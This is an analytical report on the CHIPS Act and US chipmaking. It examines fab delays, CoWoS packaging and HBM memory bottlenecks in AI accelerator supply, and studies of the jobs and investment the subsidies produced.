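Intel needs outside customers because its own processors are unlikely to fill all the fabs it has planned, but these customers are hard to win. A company that leaves TSMC has to redesign its chip for Intel's process, which can take a year or more, and then trust that Intel's yields will be good enough. Most potential customers would like to see Intel make chips in large volumes for another company first. Intel does not want to equip an expensive fab before it has orders.

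In February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its fab in New Albany, Ohio, from 2026 to 2030, citing the needs of its business and "broader market demand". In July it told local media that it might cancel the fab if it could not find more customers. Construction was continuing in June 2026.

In September 2025 Intel agreed with Nvidia to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems. The deal gave Intel a way to sell more of its own processors, but Nvidia did not commit to using Intel's fabs to make its accelerators. The Congressional Research Service mentions no customer for the Ohio fab in its July 2026 review.

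### Samsung in Texas

In November 2021 Samsung, which also makes older chips in Austin, Texas, announced a fab in nearby Taylor and planned to start production there in 2024. In December 2023 it delayed full-scale production to 2025, and by the time it reached preliminary terms with the Commerce Department in spring 2024, the date was 2026.

Samsung had no large customer it could name for the Taylor fab until July 2025, when it signed a $16.5 billion contract running to the end of 2033. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the customer was Tesla and that Taylor would make its AI6 chip. AI6 is an AI processor, but Tesla wants it mainly for cars and robots, so it would not directly replace Nvidia's accelerators in most data centres.

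The contract is large enough to matter to a single fab. Spread evenly over about eight and a half years, it is worth about $1.9 billion a year, which would pay for roughly 8,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. A 2nm wafer probably costs more, so the number would be lower. Samsung would still need other customers to fill a fab large enough to make leading-edge production economical.

### Why the fabs were late

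The companies and the Congressional Research Service give four main reasons for delays: late awards, a shortage of skilled workers, environmental reviews and a lack of customers. Several projects had more than one of these problems. Companies often explained their delays while negotiating with the government, so their accounts warrant some caution.

Samsung and TSMC both postponed fabs while waiting for federal money. Samsung pushed back its date in December 2023, four months before it had even preliminary terms, and the trade press reported that it was urging the government to pay sooner. In January 2024 TSMC postponed its second fab by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its award as one reason. GlobalFoundries, which makes older chips, reportedly held back plans to build a fab in Malta, New York, until Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

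Waiting made sense for these companies, because going ahead at full speed without a contract would have weakened their argument that they needed the money. But late funding cannot explain all of Samsung's delay. Its final award came in December 2024, and 19 months later the Congressional Research Service still reported no start of production. Fitting out a fab takes a long time, but Samsung also had no major customer for Taylor in the first half of that period.

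The shortage of skilled workers mainly affected TSMC's first fab. In July 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people who knew how to install a fab's equipment. It wanted to bring in workers from Taiwan, but a council of Arizona building unions objected. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement in which TSMC reportedly supported a local training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

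The fab started in late 2024, the year TSMC (2022) had originally planned. The labour shortage seems to have delayed the project by months at most, not the full year that TSMC had feared. It could still become a bigger problem when several companies are building at once. The Semiconductor Industry Association projects that 67,000 new jobs in the American chip industry, 58% of the new jobs, will go unfilled by 2030. The association lobbies for public support, so this projection may be too high. The Commerce Department set aside $293 million of its awards, about 1% of the direct funding, for training workers, including $65 million for TSMC.

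Environmental review mattered more for other kinds of plant. Micron had to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands for its memory fab in Clay, New York. It reportedly changed its schedule after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage, and the opening has slipped from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, but the county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Amkor, which packages chips, moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, and postponed production from 2027 to 2028. Residents had worried that industrial chemicals would get into their water, but the city said that the company needed a larger site and was responding to demand.

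In October 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised chip plants from federal environmental review, though Micron's plant still needed a review because of wetlands on the site. The exemption may speed up other projects, but there is little evidence that reviews delayed the logic fabs of TSMC, Intel or Samsung.

### The fab that AI demand brought forward

TSMC's second Arizona fab is the best evidence that customers have the most influence on these schedules. TSMC first planned to start 3nm production there in 2026. It postponed the start in January 2024, and its federal award later listed 2028. Then orders for AI chips grew, and in January 2026 Wei told investors that production would begin in the second half of 2027. American customers had urged the company to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan. In October TSMC narrowed the date to the third quarter.

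The government paid Intel the rest of its commercial award early under their August 2025 share deal, but the planned opening of Intel's Ohio fab stayed at 2030. TSMC moved its fab forward by at least several months without a larger award. The higher tax credit made the fab's machines cheaper for TSMC, but it was also available to Intel. The main difference was that TSMC had customers waiting for wafers.

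Strong demand led TSMC to speed up its schedule, but the fab will still start production at least six months later than TSMC planned in 2022. TSMC finished the building in 2025 but still has to install and adjust the machines, raise the yield and let customers test their designs on the new line.

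## Packaging and memory, the steps that limit AI chip output

Every leading accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and a place on an advanced packaging line, so the scarcest of the three determines how many accelerators the industry can finish. If suppliers can provide logic for 100 accelerators, packaging for 80 and memory for 60, the industry gets 60. As a formula:

accelerators = min(logic, packaging, memory)

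Each term is the number of accelerators that the supply of one input would allow, and "min" takes the smallest. In this example, neither a new logic fab nor a new packaging plant would increase output. The rule works better over a year than over a month, because companies can store dies and memory until the missing part arrives. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, from raw materials to finished products, according to Epoch AI.

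### What the output of one fab would need

Suppose a fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, all of them for accelerators. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which would be enough for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if they could cover it completely. Rectangular dies leave gaps at the round edge, so only about 64 fit. The die size is realistic, since the die in Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, measures 814 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis. If 70% of the dies work and each accelerator uses two, as Nvidia's Blackwell does, the fab can supply

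20,000 × 64 × 0.70 ÷ 2 = 448,000 accelerators a month.

A few of these will fail in packaging. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports a packaging yield of more than 98%, and a 2% loss leaves about 440,000 accelerators. If each CoWoS wafer holds 15 accelerators and each accelerator has eight HBM stacks, they require about 29,000 wafers and 3.5 million stacks. The failures use another 600 wafers and 70,000 stacks.

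These numbers are large compared with what the world can produce. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate that TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that packaging contractors could add 50,000 to 60,000. For memory, figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) imply world demand for HBM of about 360 million gigabytes a month in 2026. If each accelerator carries 288 gigabytes, as Nvidia's B300 does, the example needs about 129 million.

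| Input | Needed each month, with failures | Share of the 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 20,000 wafers | About 5% of TSMC's output at 3nm to 5nm |
| CoWoS packaging | 30,000 wafers | 21% to 25% of TSMC's capacity, or about 15% with contractors |
| HBM | 3.6 million stacks | About 35% of world demand |

A fab with about a twentieth of TSMC's advanced logic output could use more than a third of the world's HBM. If the designers could buy only 2.4 million stacks a month, they could package 300,000 accelerators a month, and doubling the fab's output to 40,000 wafers would not increase that number.

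These results depend on the assumed yield and package size. At a 50% yield, the fab would supply logic for only 320,000 accelerators. If the packages were larger and only ten fitted on a CoWoS wafer, the original 448,000 accelerators would need about 45,000 wafers. The capacity figures are also uncertain because TSMC doesn't publish them. Epoch AI uses a lower range, 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, for the end of 2026.

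### How much of each input AI uses

Epoch AI has the most detailed public estimates of how much of each input goes into accelerators. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold each quarter, mostly from company revenue. It then multiplies by the parts each chip needs, adds an allowance for dies and memory lost to poor yields, and shifts the result 8 to 10 weeks earlier to account for production time. For Nvidia and AMD, it also adds chips and parts still in inventory.

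Finally, it divides by the world's supply of each input. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue at each node by an estimated wafer price, then scales up the result, assuming TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. It measures HBM in dollars, using suppliers' market estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

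Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 12% of the world's leading-edge logic in 2025 but more than 90% of both HBM and CoWoS capacity. It also gives a lower estimate of their CoWoS share, 80% to 85%, for the months after TSMC had expanded. The higher estimate compares their chip production for all of 2025 with packaging capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. By quarter, their CoWoS share was 98% at the end of 2024, 99% in early 2025, and 83% to 86% for the rest of that year.

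Epoch AI's methodology gives the designers' share of packaging supply as 87% for the calendar year. It implies a supply of about 640,000 wafers, of which the designers used some 560,000. Dividing that 560,000 by the smaller supply of the earlier period gives 90% to 97%, so the estimates of how much packaging the designers used are nearly the same. The methodology gives a slightly lower share for logic, about 10%, for much the same reason.

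Some of these estimates can be checked against other figures. When American export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that is 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to the bank JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. The estimates for Google are further apart, at 51,000 wafers from Epoch AI and 70,000 from JP Morgan. Errors of that size would not change the broad contrast between logic and the other inputs.

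A high share doesn't prove that an input is scarce, though. HBM has few uses outside AI, so accelerators would take most of it even in a glut. The low share for logic is more informative, because it means that an accelerator designer that wanted more wafers in 2025 could outbid a phone maker for them. Bidding more for HBM would only take it from another accelerator designer, without increasing the total number of accelerators.

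### From packaging to memory, and then to logic

Packaging was already limiting the supply of accelerators in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month, about half of what the fab in the example would need. The shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers were using almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity.

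TSMC then raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. Capacity can grow this fast partly because packaging machines arrive fairly quickly. The wait is at least seven to nine months (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), whereas a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would be a 19-fold increase.

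Memory became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. The four designers' share of the world's HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason is that newer accelerators carry much more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. Part of the rise also came from American export controls, which had removed Chinese buyers from the market. Memory's share of component costs rose too, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%, by Epoch AI's estimates. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

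In 2026 the shortage spread to 3nm logic. Phones and personal computers had used most 3nm wafers until then, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their main accelerators to 3nm. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected AI products to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These forecasts include server processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3nm lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run close to 100% or above since late that year. TSMC can exceed 100% for a while by postponing maintenance.

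Accelerator designers therefore have less room to outbid phone makers than they had in 2025. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 wafers, a quarter of the phone industry's 3nm wafers for 2026, would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. That is about 6 per wafer, compared with 22 in the example above, probably because each Rubin system also needs processors and networking chips made at 3nm. The extra accelerators would also need memory and packaging. Reports differ on whether TSMC would release the wafers. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC gives AI customers priority, while CNAS says it reserves capacity for reliable older customers such as Apple.

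### Is packaging still a bottleneck?

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS capacity "tight but easing". They argued that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. They also pointed to alternatives, including packaging contractors and Intel's EMIB, a rival method that Google and Amazon have begun to use.

In July, C.C. Wei of TSMC described the company's CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3nm and 2nm production and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC has considered charging 20% more for CoWoS, which would make little sense if it had idle packaging lines.

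These accounts are compatible if the shortage is shrinking but not over. The investors whom TrendForce cites put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% in June 2026 and expected it to fall to 10% by the end of the year. A 10% gap would still limit output for a company that hasn't booked enough capacity. CNAS cites reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of CoWoS capacity.

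Long contracts fix how much of each input a company gets, so the tightest input can differ from one company to another. That may explain why executives disagree. In January 2026 Wei told analysts that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers. In March Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said it was memory. CNAS collected these and other statements, but they are fairly weak evidence because chipmakers and AI companies both benefit when investors believe demand is overwhelming.

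Rental prices are better evidence. CNAS found that renting Nvidia's H100, on sale since about 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones replace them.

### Why suppliers did not build sooner

The AI spending boom began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. CNAS attributes this largely to earlier losses. During the car-chip shortage, customers ordered more than they needed, and chipmakers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants.

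Memory makers have particular reason to be careful about adding capacity. Repeated gluts reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Memory makers were also losing money in 2023, so they cut investment in new plants just before demand rose sharply. This caution was reasonable for the suppliers, since building too much could bankrupt them, a greater risk than losing some sales by building too little.

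In response to the shortage, CNAS wants Congress to spend more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and received $30 million for 2026. It also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, arguing that every chip sold there "is one fewer available to U.S. companies".

The last claim is roughly right but too simple. An H200 sold to China uses 4nm logic, so it doesn't directly take a 3nm wafer away from a Rubin accelerator. But it uses packaging capacity and 141 gigabytes of HBM, about half as much as a B300 uses. If memory is the tightest input, two H200s sold to China might deprive American companies of one newer, much faster accelerator. If 3nm logic is the tightest, the loss is smaller.

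### How HBM takes memory away from phones, laptops and cars

HBM is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and memory makers produce both in the same kind of fab. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the newest generation, HBM4. A wafer that could supply ordinary DRAM for 300 laptops would therefore yield only as many gigabytes of HBM as 75 to 100 laptops use.

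Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of world DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. At three to four times the wafer area per bit of ordinary DRAM, it would take 22% to 28% of the wafers. Memory makers can't add many wafers quickly because they have run out of cleanroom space, so most of the growth in HBM uses wafers that would otherwise go to ordinary memory.

Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS, and analysts expected personal computer sales to fall by 11% and smartphone sales by 13% in 2026. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that memory can make up as much as 30% of the cost of a device's parts, and that Dell had planned to raise its computer prices by 15% to 20%. Carmakers are again in a weak position because they can't quickly switch suppliers.

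High prices for ordinary memory have also made it harder for AI companies to get more HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable, which gave memory makers a reason to switch production to it. By March 2026, margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or passed those on HBM. Accelerator designers who want more HBM than they contracted for would probably have to pay enough to make switching worthwhile again.

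Weaker sales of phones and computers could free some capacity to make HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 20% to 27% of that demand. Their main forecast is a smaller fall of 10% to 15%, which they think memory makers have already planned for.

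Nine trade associations have asked the administration to intervene, partly by reviewing how it uses CHIPS Act money. Apple wants permission to buy memory from Chinese companies, which the US now restricts because of suspected links to China's military. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron oppose both ideas and say that intervention could distort the market. They also have a commercial reason to object, since they profit from the high prices and would face new competitors.

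New plants won't bring much relief for at least a year or two. Intel's chief executive has said there will be no relief until 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. SK Hynix might have reason to exaggerate, because customers who fear a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts.

### Packaging in Arizona

The United States has put public money into packaging and memory, but none of the main new plants was open by December 2026. The dates below for Amkor's first phase and Micron's New York fab come from the Congressional Research Service. SK Hynix gave the date for its Indiana plant when it announced the project in April 2024.

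| Project | What it will do | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona, phase 1 | Advanced packaging and testing | 2028 |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona, phase 2 | More of the same | Construction from late 2027, complete by the end of 2029 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | Advanced packaging | No firm date; early construction work began in 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Packaging of HBM | Second half of 2028 |
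| Micron, Idaho, two fabs | DRAM | 2027 at the earliest |
| Micron, Clay, New York | DRAM | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Seven companies with letters of intent | Research on optics, memory, packaging and other technologies | No production dates |

Accelerator dies from TSMC's first Arizona fab therefore still have to go abroad for CoWoS packaging, almost certainly to Taiwan in most cases. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) briefly mentions such shipments, but the dates in the table are stronger evidence.

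The flight adds little to the half year it takes to make an accelerator. Competition for packaging is a bigger problem, because dies from Arizona need the same packaging lines as dies from Taiwan. If those lines are full, extra wafers from Arizona have to wait and don't increase the output of finished chips.

Amkor, an American packaging contractor that won a CHIPS Act award, has the most advanced plans. In September 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to about $12 billion. Customers had already committed to more cleanroom space than the 33,000 square metres in the first phase, so Amkor will add 60,000 square metres in a second phase. Amkor states its planned capacity in floor space rather than wafers, which makes it hard to compare with TSMC's capacity in Taiwan.

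In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement on chip packaging in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor so it can offer customers American packaging without waiting for its own plants (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). In July, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance so that Amkor can expand in the United States (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). Nvidia probably expects packaging to stay scarce, since customers rarely pay that much for services they won't receive for years.

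TSMC may also use Arizona for a later packaging method, which builds the assemblies on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. More large packages fit on a panel because less space is wasted at the edges. TrendForce expects an Nvidia platform called Feynman to be the first to use the method, with mass production in 2028 or 2029 in both Taiwan and Arizona. TSMC planned to start pilot production only in mid-2027, so these dates could easily slip.

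Even if every plan succeeds, Taiwan will have far more packaging capacity when the Arizona plants open. According to AsiaAI.FYI, TSMC plans to reach 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by 2028, about twice its capacity at the end of 2026.

### Memory in Idaho, New York and Indiana

Micron is the only American company that mass-produces DRAM, and its CHIPS Act award of more than $6 billion is by far the largest for memory. CSIS reports that Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States today, and that public support should help raise that share to 10% over the next decade. Its two new fabs in Idaho will not open until at least 2027 and will then need time to reach full output.

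More American DRAM would not automatically mean more HBM, because Micron has to stack the dies and can choose to sell them as ordinary memory if that pays better. Micron has also had trouble meeting Nvidia's data-transfer target for HBM4, which is difficult for all the memory makers. Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that it was behind SK Hynix and Samsung. The Idaho fabs could still help indirectly by supplying more ordinary DRAM. That would lower its price and give all three companies more reason to use their other lines for HBM.

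SK Hynix is due to receive more than $450 million for its plant in Indiana. The plant will package HBM using DRAM wafers from elsewhere, so it won't increase the supply of DRAM dies. CSIS doesn't expect SK Hynix's new plants in the United States and South Korea to ease the shortage before late 2027, and the Indiana plant is due to start later than that.

### The letters of intent of July 2026

On 29 July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million in research funding, most of it for technologies that could matter to AI. The three largest sums make up 78% of the total, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Plans to Invest US$874 Million* (2026):

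- GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to develop optical connections between chips. The department hopes that this will bring the technology forward by two to three years.
- Kepler Computing could receive up to $245 million for a new kind of memory that might offer an alternative to today's HBM.
- Multibeam could receive up to $140 million for ways of assembling, stacking and connecting several chips.

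Each company still has to pass a detailed review, and the final sums may be lower. In return for the money, the department will take minority stakes in the companies.

Cytera welcomes the programme because it targets bottlenecks in AI computing rather than trying to recreate Taiwan's foundries at public expense. The choice of projects supports this view, since memory and packaging have limited accelerator output more than logic has for most of the boom. But the projects are at the research or early commercial stage and will not add HBM or CoWoS capacity during the present shortage. Kepler's memory, for example, would have to work in volume production, and then Nvidia or another designer would have to build an accelerator around it.

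The sums for memory and packaging are also small. Kepler and Multibeam together could receive up to $385 million, about a quarter of what Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor in advance that month.

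## How much of the investment the subsidies caused

Some of the new American fabs would exist without public money. Economists use the word additionality for the part of an investment that would not have happened without the subsidy. For example, if a company that would otherwise have built nothing receives a $7 billion tax credit for a $20 billion fab, the government pays 35 cents for each extra dollar of investment. If the company would have built half as much anyway, the government pays 70 cents. If it would have built the whole fab anyway, the credit adds no investment.

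The answer also depends on whether one counts investment in the United States or worldwide. A fab that TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan adds to US investment but not to the world's supply of wafers.

Nobody can observe what TSMC would have done without the CHIPS Act, because subsidies, tariffs, demand for AI chips, and fear of a war or blockade around Taiwan all pushed it to build in the United States. Suppose a fab costs $3 billion more in Arizona than in Taiwan, but by building it there TSMC would get $7 billion in subsidies, avoid $2 billion in tariffs, and earn an extra $2 billion from customers who will pay more for chips made outside Taiwan. The subsidies alone would cover the extra cost, but so would the tariff savings and extra revenue together. The subsidies would then have no additionality in the strict sense, because TSMC would build the fab without them. If there were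 no tariffs, however, the subsidies would be decisive, because the extra revenue alone wouldn't cover the extra cost.

Economists usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing places it affects with places it doesn't. Two studies have done this for the CHIPS Act. Both mainly measure jobs, because employment figures come out sooner than figures on plant output.

### Jobs in counties with chip plants

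*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) uses official employment records from 2015 to early 2025. It makes two difference-in-differences comparisons, each of which subtracts the change in employment in one group of counties from the change in another. The method assumes that employment in both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. The figures here come from the final version of June 2026.

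| Comparison | Affected counties | Extra chip jobs per county | Increase | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with chip facilities, against high-tech counties without any | 149 | 110 | 12.7% | About 16,400 |
| Counties with fabs, against counties with only other chip facilities | 83 | 180 | 11.8% | About 14,900 |

The last column multiplies the extra jobs by the number of counties. The study also estimates 15,000 to 30,000 indirect jobs. Most are in construction and may last only as long as the building work. In May 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast 42,000 new jobs in the chip industry itself, nearly three times what the study found.

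The effects began around June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill, 14 months before Biden signed the law. Erten and colleagues think companies hired early because they expected the subsidies. On 19 May 2021, the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed the bill, shares in chipmakers with American plants rose faster than the market. In July, at an event with Schumer and the Commerce Secretary, GlobalFoundries announced a $1 billion expansion in Malta, New York, that would add about 1,000 workers. In November, SkyWater, a small foundry in Minnesota, told investors it was confident the bill would become law, and it added 100 jobs at about the same time.

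### The law or the shortage?

The 2021 shortage could also explain the hiring. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, a Harvard economist, points out in a comment published with the study that the control counties had almost no chip jobs, never more than 3,000 in total. Suppose the shortage had led every chip plant in the country to hire 10% more people. A county with 870 chip jobs would gain 87, a county with none would gain none, and the study's method would attribute all 87 to the law.

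Chodorow-Reich also compared chip employment with national employment in other high-tech industries, and found that chip employment did grow unusually fast from May 2021. Something was evidently affecting chipmakers in particular, but it could have been the shortage or the bill.

Erten and colleagues reply that chips were already very scarce in late 2020, about five months before the hiring began. This point is fair but not strong, because a company might well take five months to decide that extra orders will last and to recruit people. The jump in share prices shows that investors expected subsidies, but it is weak evidence of why companies hired.

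Evidence from abroad is mixed. In Canada, employment in the industry only recovered to its pre-pandemic level. In Germany, it appears to have risen from spring 2021 and fallen again in 2024, much as in the United States, once Chodorow-Reich removed jumps that came from reclassifying factories. The prospect of US subsidies would not explain the German rise. Chodorow-Reich also suggests that the shortage and the promised subsidies may both have been necessary, because the shortage meant that companies had to expand somewhere and the subsidies led them to do it in America.

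Erten said in the discussion of the paper that the team had also run a fairer test, which compared only counties with chip plants. Employment rose more in the counties that later won awards than in those that did not, though the difference was smaller than in the main estimates. This test could still overstate the subsidies' effect, since the Commerce Department may have chosen companies that were already growing.

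Pinelopi Goldberg, a Yale economist who wrote a second comment, notes that the national increase in chip jobs had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, when Intel was laying people off. The first large awards became final only in November 2024, so employment rose before the government had paid out anything and was falling by the time it did.

The estimate of about 15,000 jobs is probably higher than the number the law caused in 2021 and 2022. But the estimate could also miss some jobs, because the official records protect companies' confidentiality by hiding the figures for counties with about a quarter of chip workers, and some of those counties later won awards.

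### The county with the largest fabs

Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, has TSMC's fabs and Intel's Chandler plants. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wu and Liu studied how this investment affected local employment. They compared the county up to the end of 2025 with a "synthetic" Maricopa, a weighted mix of similar counties whose employment had followed much the same path before TSMC broke ground in April 2021.

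| Type of work | Average effect since April 2021 | Effect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | No measurable change | About 1,300 fewer jobs |
| Construction | 9,700 more jobs | 14,900 more jobs |
| Suppliers | 7,100 more jobs | 11,600 more jobs |

TSMC hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel cut its Arizona workforce over the same period. More than 80% of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services. Specialised suppliers still make most of their products elsewhere, and Wu and Liu think these suppliers will move production to Arizona only when the fabs there buy enough to justify the cost. The figure for suppliers is uncertain because there was only one county to study, and the effect was statistically clear in at most four of the eight supplier industries.

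The two studies seem to disagree, since Erten and colleagues found a 12% rise in chip jobs across the country and Wu and Liu found no rise in the county with the most investment. Intel's cuts explain part of the difference, and the choice of comparison counties probably explains some of the rest. For chip manufacturing, Wu and Liu compared the county only with others that had at least 100 chip jobs, so a boom that lifted the whole industry would not show up in their result. They excluded only counties with investments above $10 billion, so some of the comparison counties may also have gained from smaller subsidised projects.

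Wu and Liu also divide the $14.5 billion in grants to Intel and TSMC by the 26,500 construction and supplier jobs of 2025, which gives about $550,000 per job, or nearly $1 million with tax credits. Earlier studies of government stimulus found $22,000 to $125,000 per job. Counting Intel's whole $7.9 billion award, which also covers plants in Oregon and Ohio, inflates the $550,000 figure. The cost per job should also fall as more fabs open.

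In another respect, the figure may be far too low. Wu and Liu measure the effect of the investment, and they treat all of it as a result of the subsidies. If half of the jobs would have come to Arizona anyway, each job the subsidies added cost $1.1 million. Their study cannot show how many would have come anyway, because it compares Maricopa with counties that had no huge new fabs rather than with what Maricopa would have looked like with the same companies and no subsidies.

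### What job counts say about chip output

Job counts can show whether and when companies responded to the law. Construction jobs are also an early sign of capacity, since work on a fab begins years before it processes wafers. But job counts are a poor guide to how many chips a country makes, and almost useless for telling which kinds.

Chipmaking uses a lot of machinery and few people. In 2022 the American industry invested about $100,000 per employee, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole, according to Wu and Liu. TSMC has about 3,500 employees in Arizona. If its first fab there processes 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, worth $18,500 each, it produces $0.6 million to $1.9 million of wafers per employee each year.

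Jobs and output can move in opposite directions. In 2021 and 2022 chip employment rose across the country, although none of the new leading-edge fabs was open. In 2025 Maricopa County had fewer chip jobs than its synthetic counterpart, yet by the end of that year fabs there were making TSMC's 4nm chips and Intel's 18A processors. The official industry category also counts technicians who make microcontrollers together with those who make accelerator dies, so even a large rise in chip jobs could leave the supply of AI chips unchanged.

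Goldberg argues that the real test is whether the plants are producing, what generation of chip they make, and at what cost. So far, the evidence on those questions comes from TSMC's first fab and Intel's fab in Chandler.

Politicians still promote the fabs largely as a source of jobs. The White House expects TSMC's completed campus to create more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC expects to employ just over 18,000 people there, so most of those workers would have to be builders or work for other companies.

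### TSMC's pledges, date by date

The timing of TSMC's increases in planned investment also rules out some of the explanations, because a change that came after an increase can't have caused it.

| Date | Planned total for Arizona | Federal support at that point | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | Promised, but not in law | American worries about relying on Taiwan |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | CHIPS Act and 25% tax credit | Customers wanting a supply outside Taiwan |
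| April 2024 | $65 billion | Preliminary terms for $6.6 billion in grants | Growing AI demand |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | No new award | Tariff threats, strong AI demand |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | No new award; credit now 35% | Deal with Taiwan, very strong AI demand |

TSMC's first plan came a month before senators introduced the original chip bill, so the law cannot have caused it, but the prospect of support may have. Federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers, and TSMC's announcement referred to a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona. The AI boom had not begun, and Trump was not yet threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips.

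The December 2022 increase is the best evidence that the subsidies affected investment. It came four months after the CHIPS Act became law and about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for the AI boom to have influenced it. Concern about Taiwan's security could also explain the increase, because China had held large military exercises around the island that August.

TSMC announced the April 2024 increase on the same day as its preliminary terms with the Commerce Department, and the award covered all three fabs in the plan. The two sides had presumably negotiated the third fab and the grant together. Demand for AI chips was also growing fast by then, so TSMC might eventually have added a fab without the grant.

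The grants could explain at most the first $65 billion of TSMC's planned investment, about a quarter of the present total, because its direct award stayed at $6.6 billion while its plans grew by another $200 billion. The tax credit is harder to rule out as a cause of the later growth because it increases with the investment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025, too late to have prompted the March 2025 pledge unless TSMC expected the increase. The higher rate could have influenced the July 2026 pledge.

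The table leaves out the $365 billion that Trump cited at the Arizona ceremony on 4 December 2026, because TSMC puts the total at $265 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that the latest formal statements from TSMC and NIST also give $265 billion. If TSMC invests a further $100 billion, it will have done so without a larger grant.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the tax credit was due to close to new construction. Demand could explain the timing, but a company that expected to claim 35% of a fab's cost also had a strong reason to start before the end of the year. If the credit did influence the timing, it would have brought the fab forward without necessarily causing TSMC to build it.

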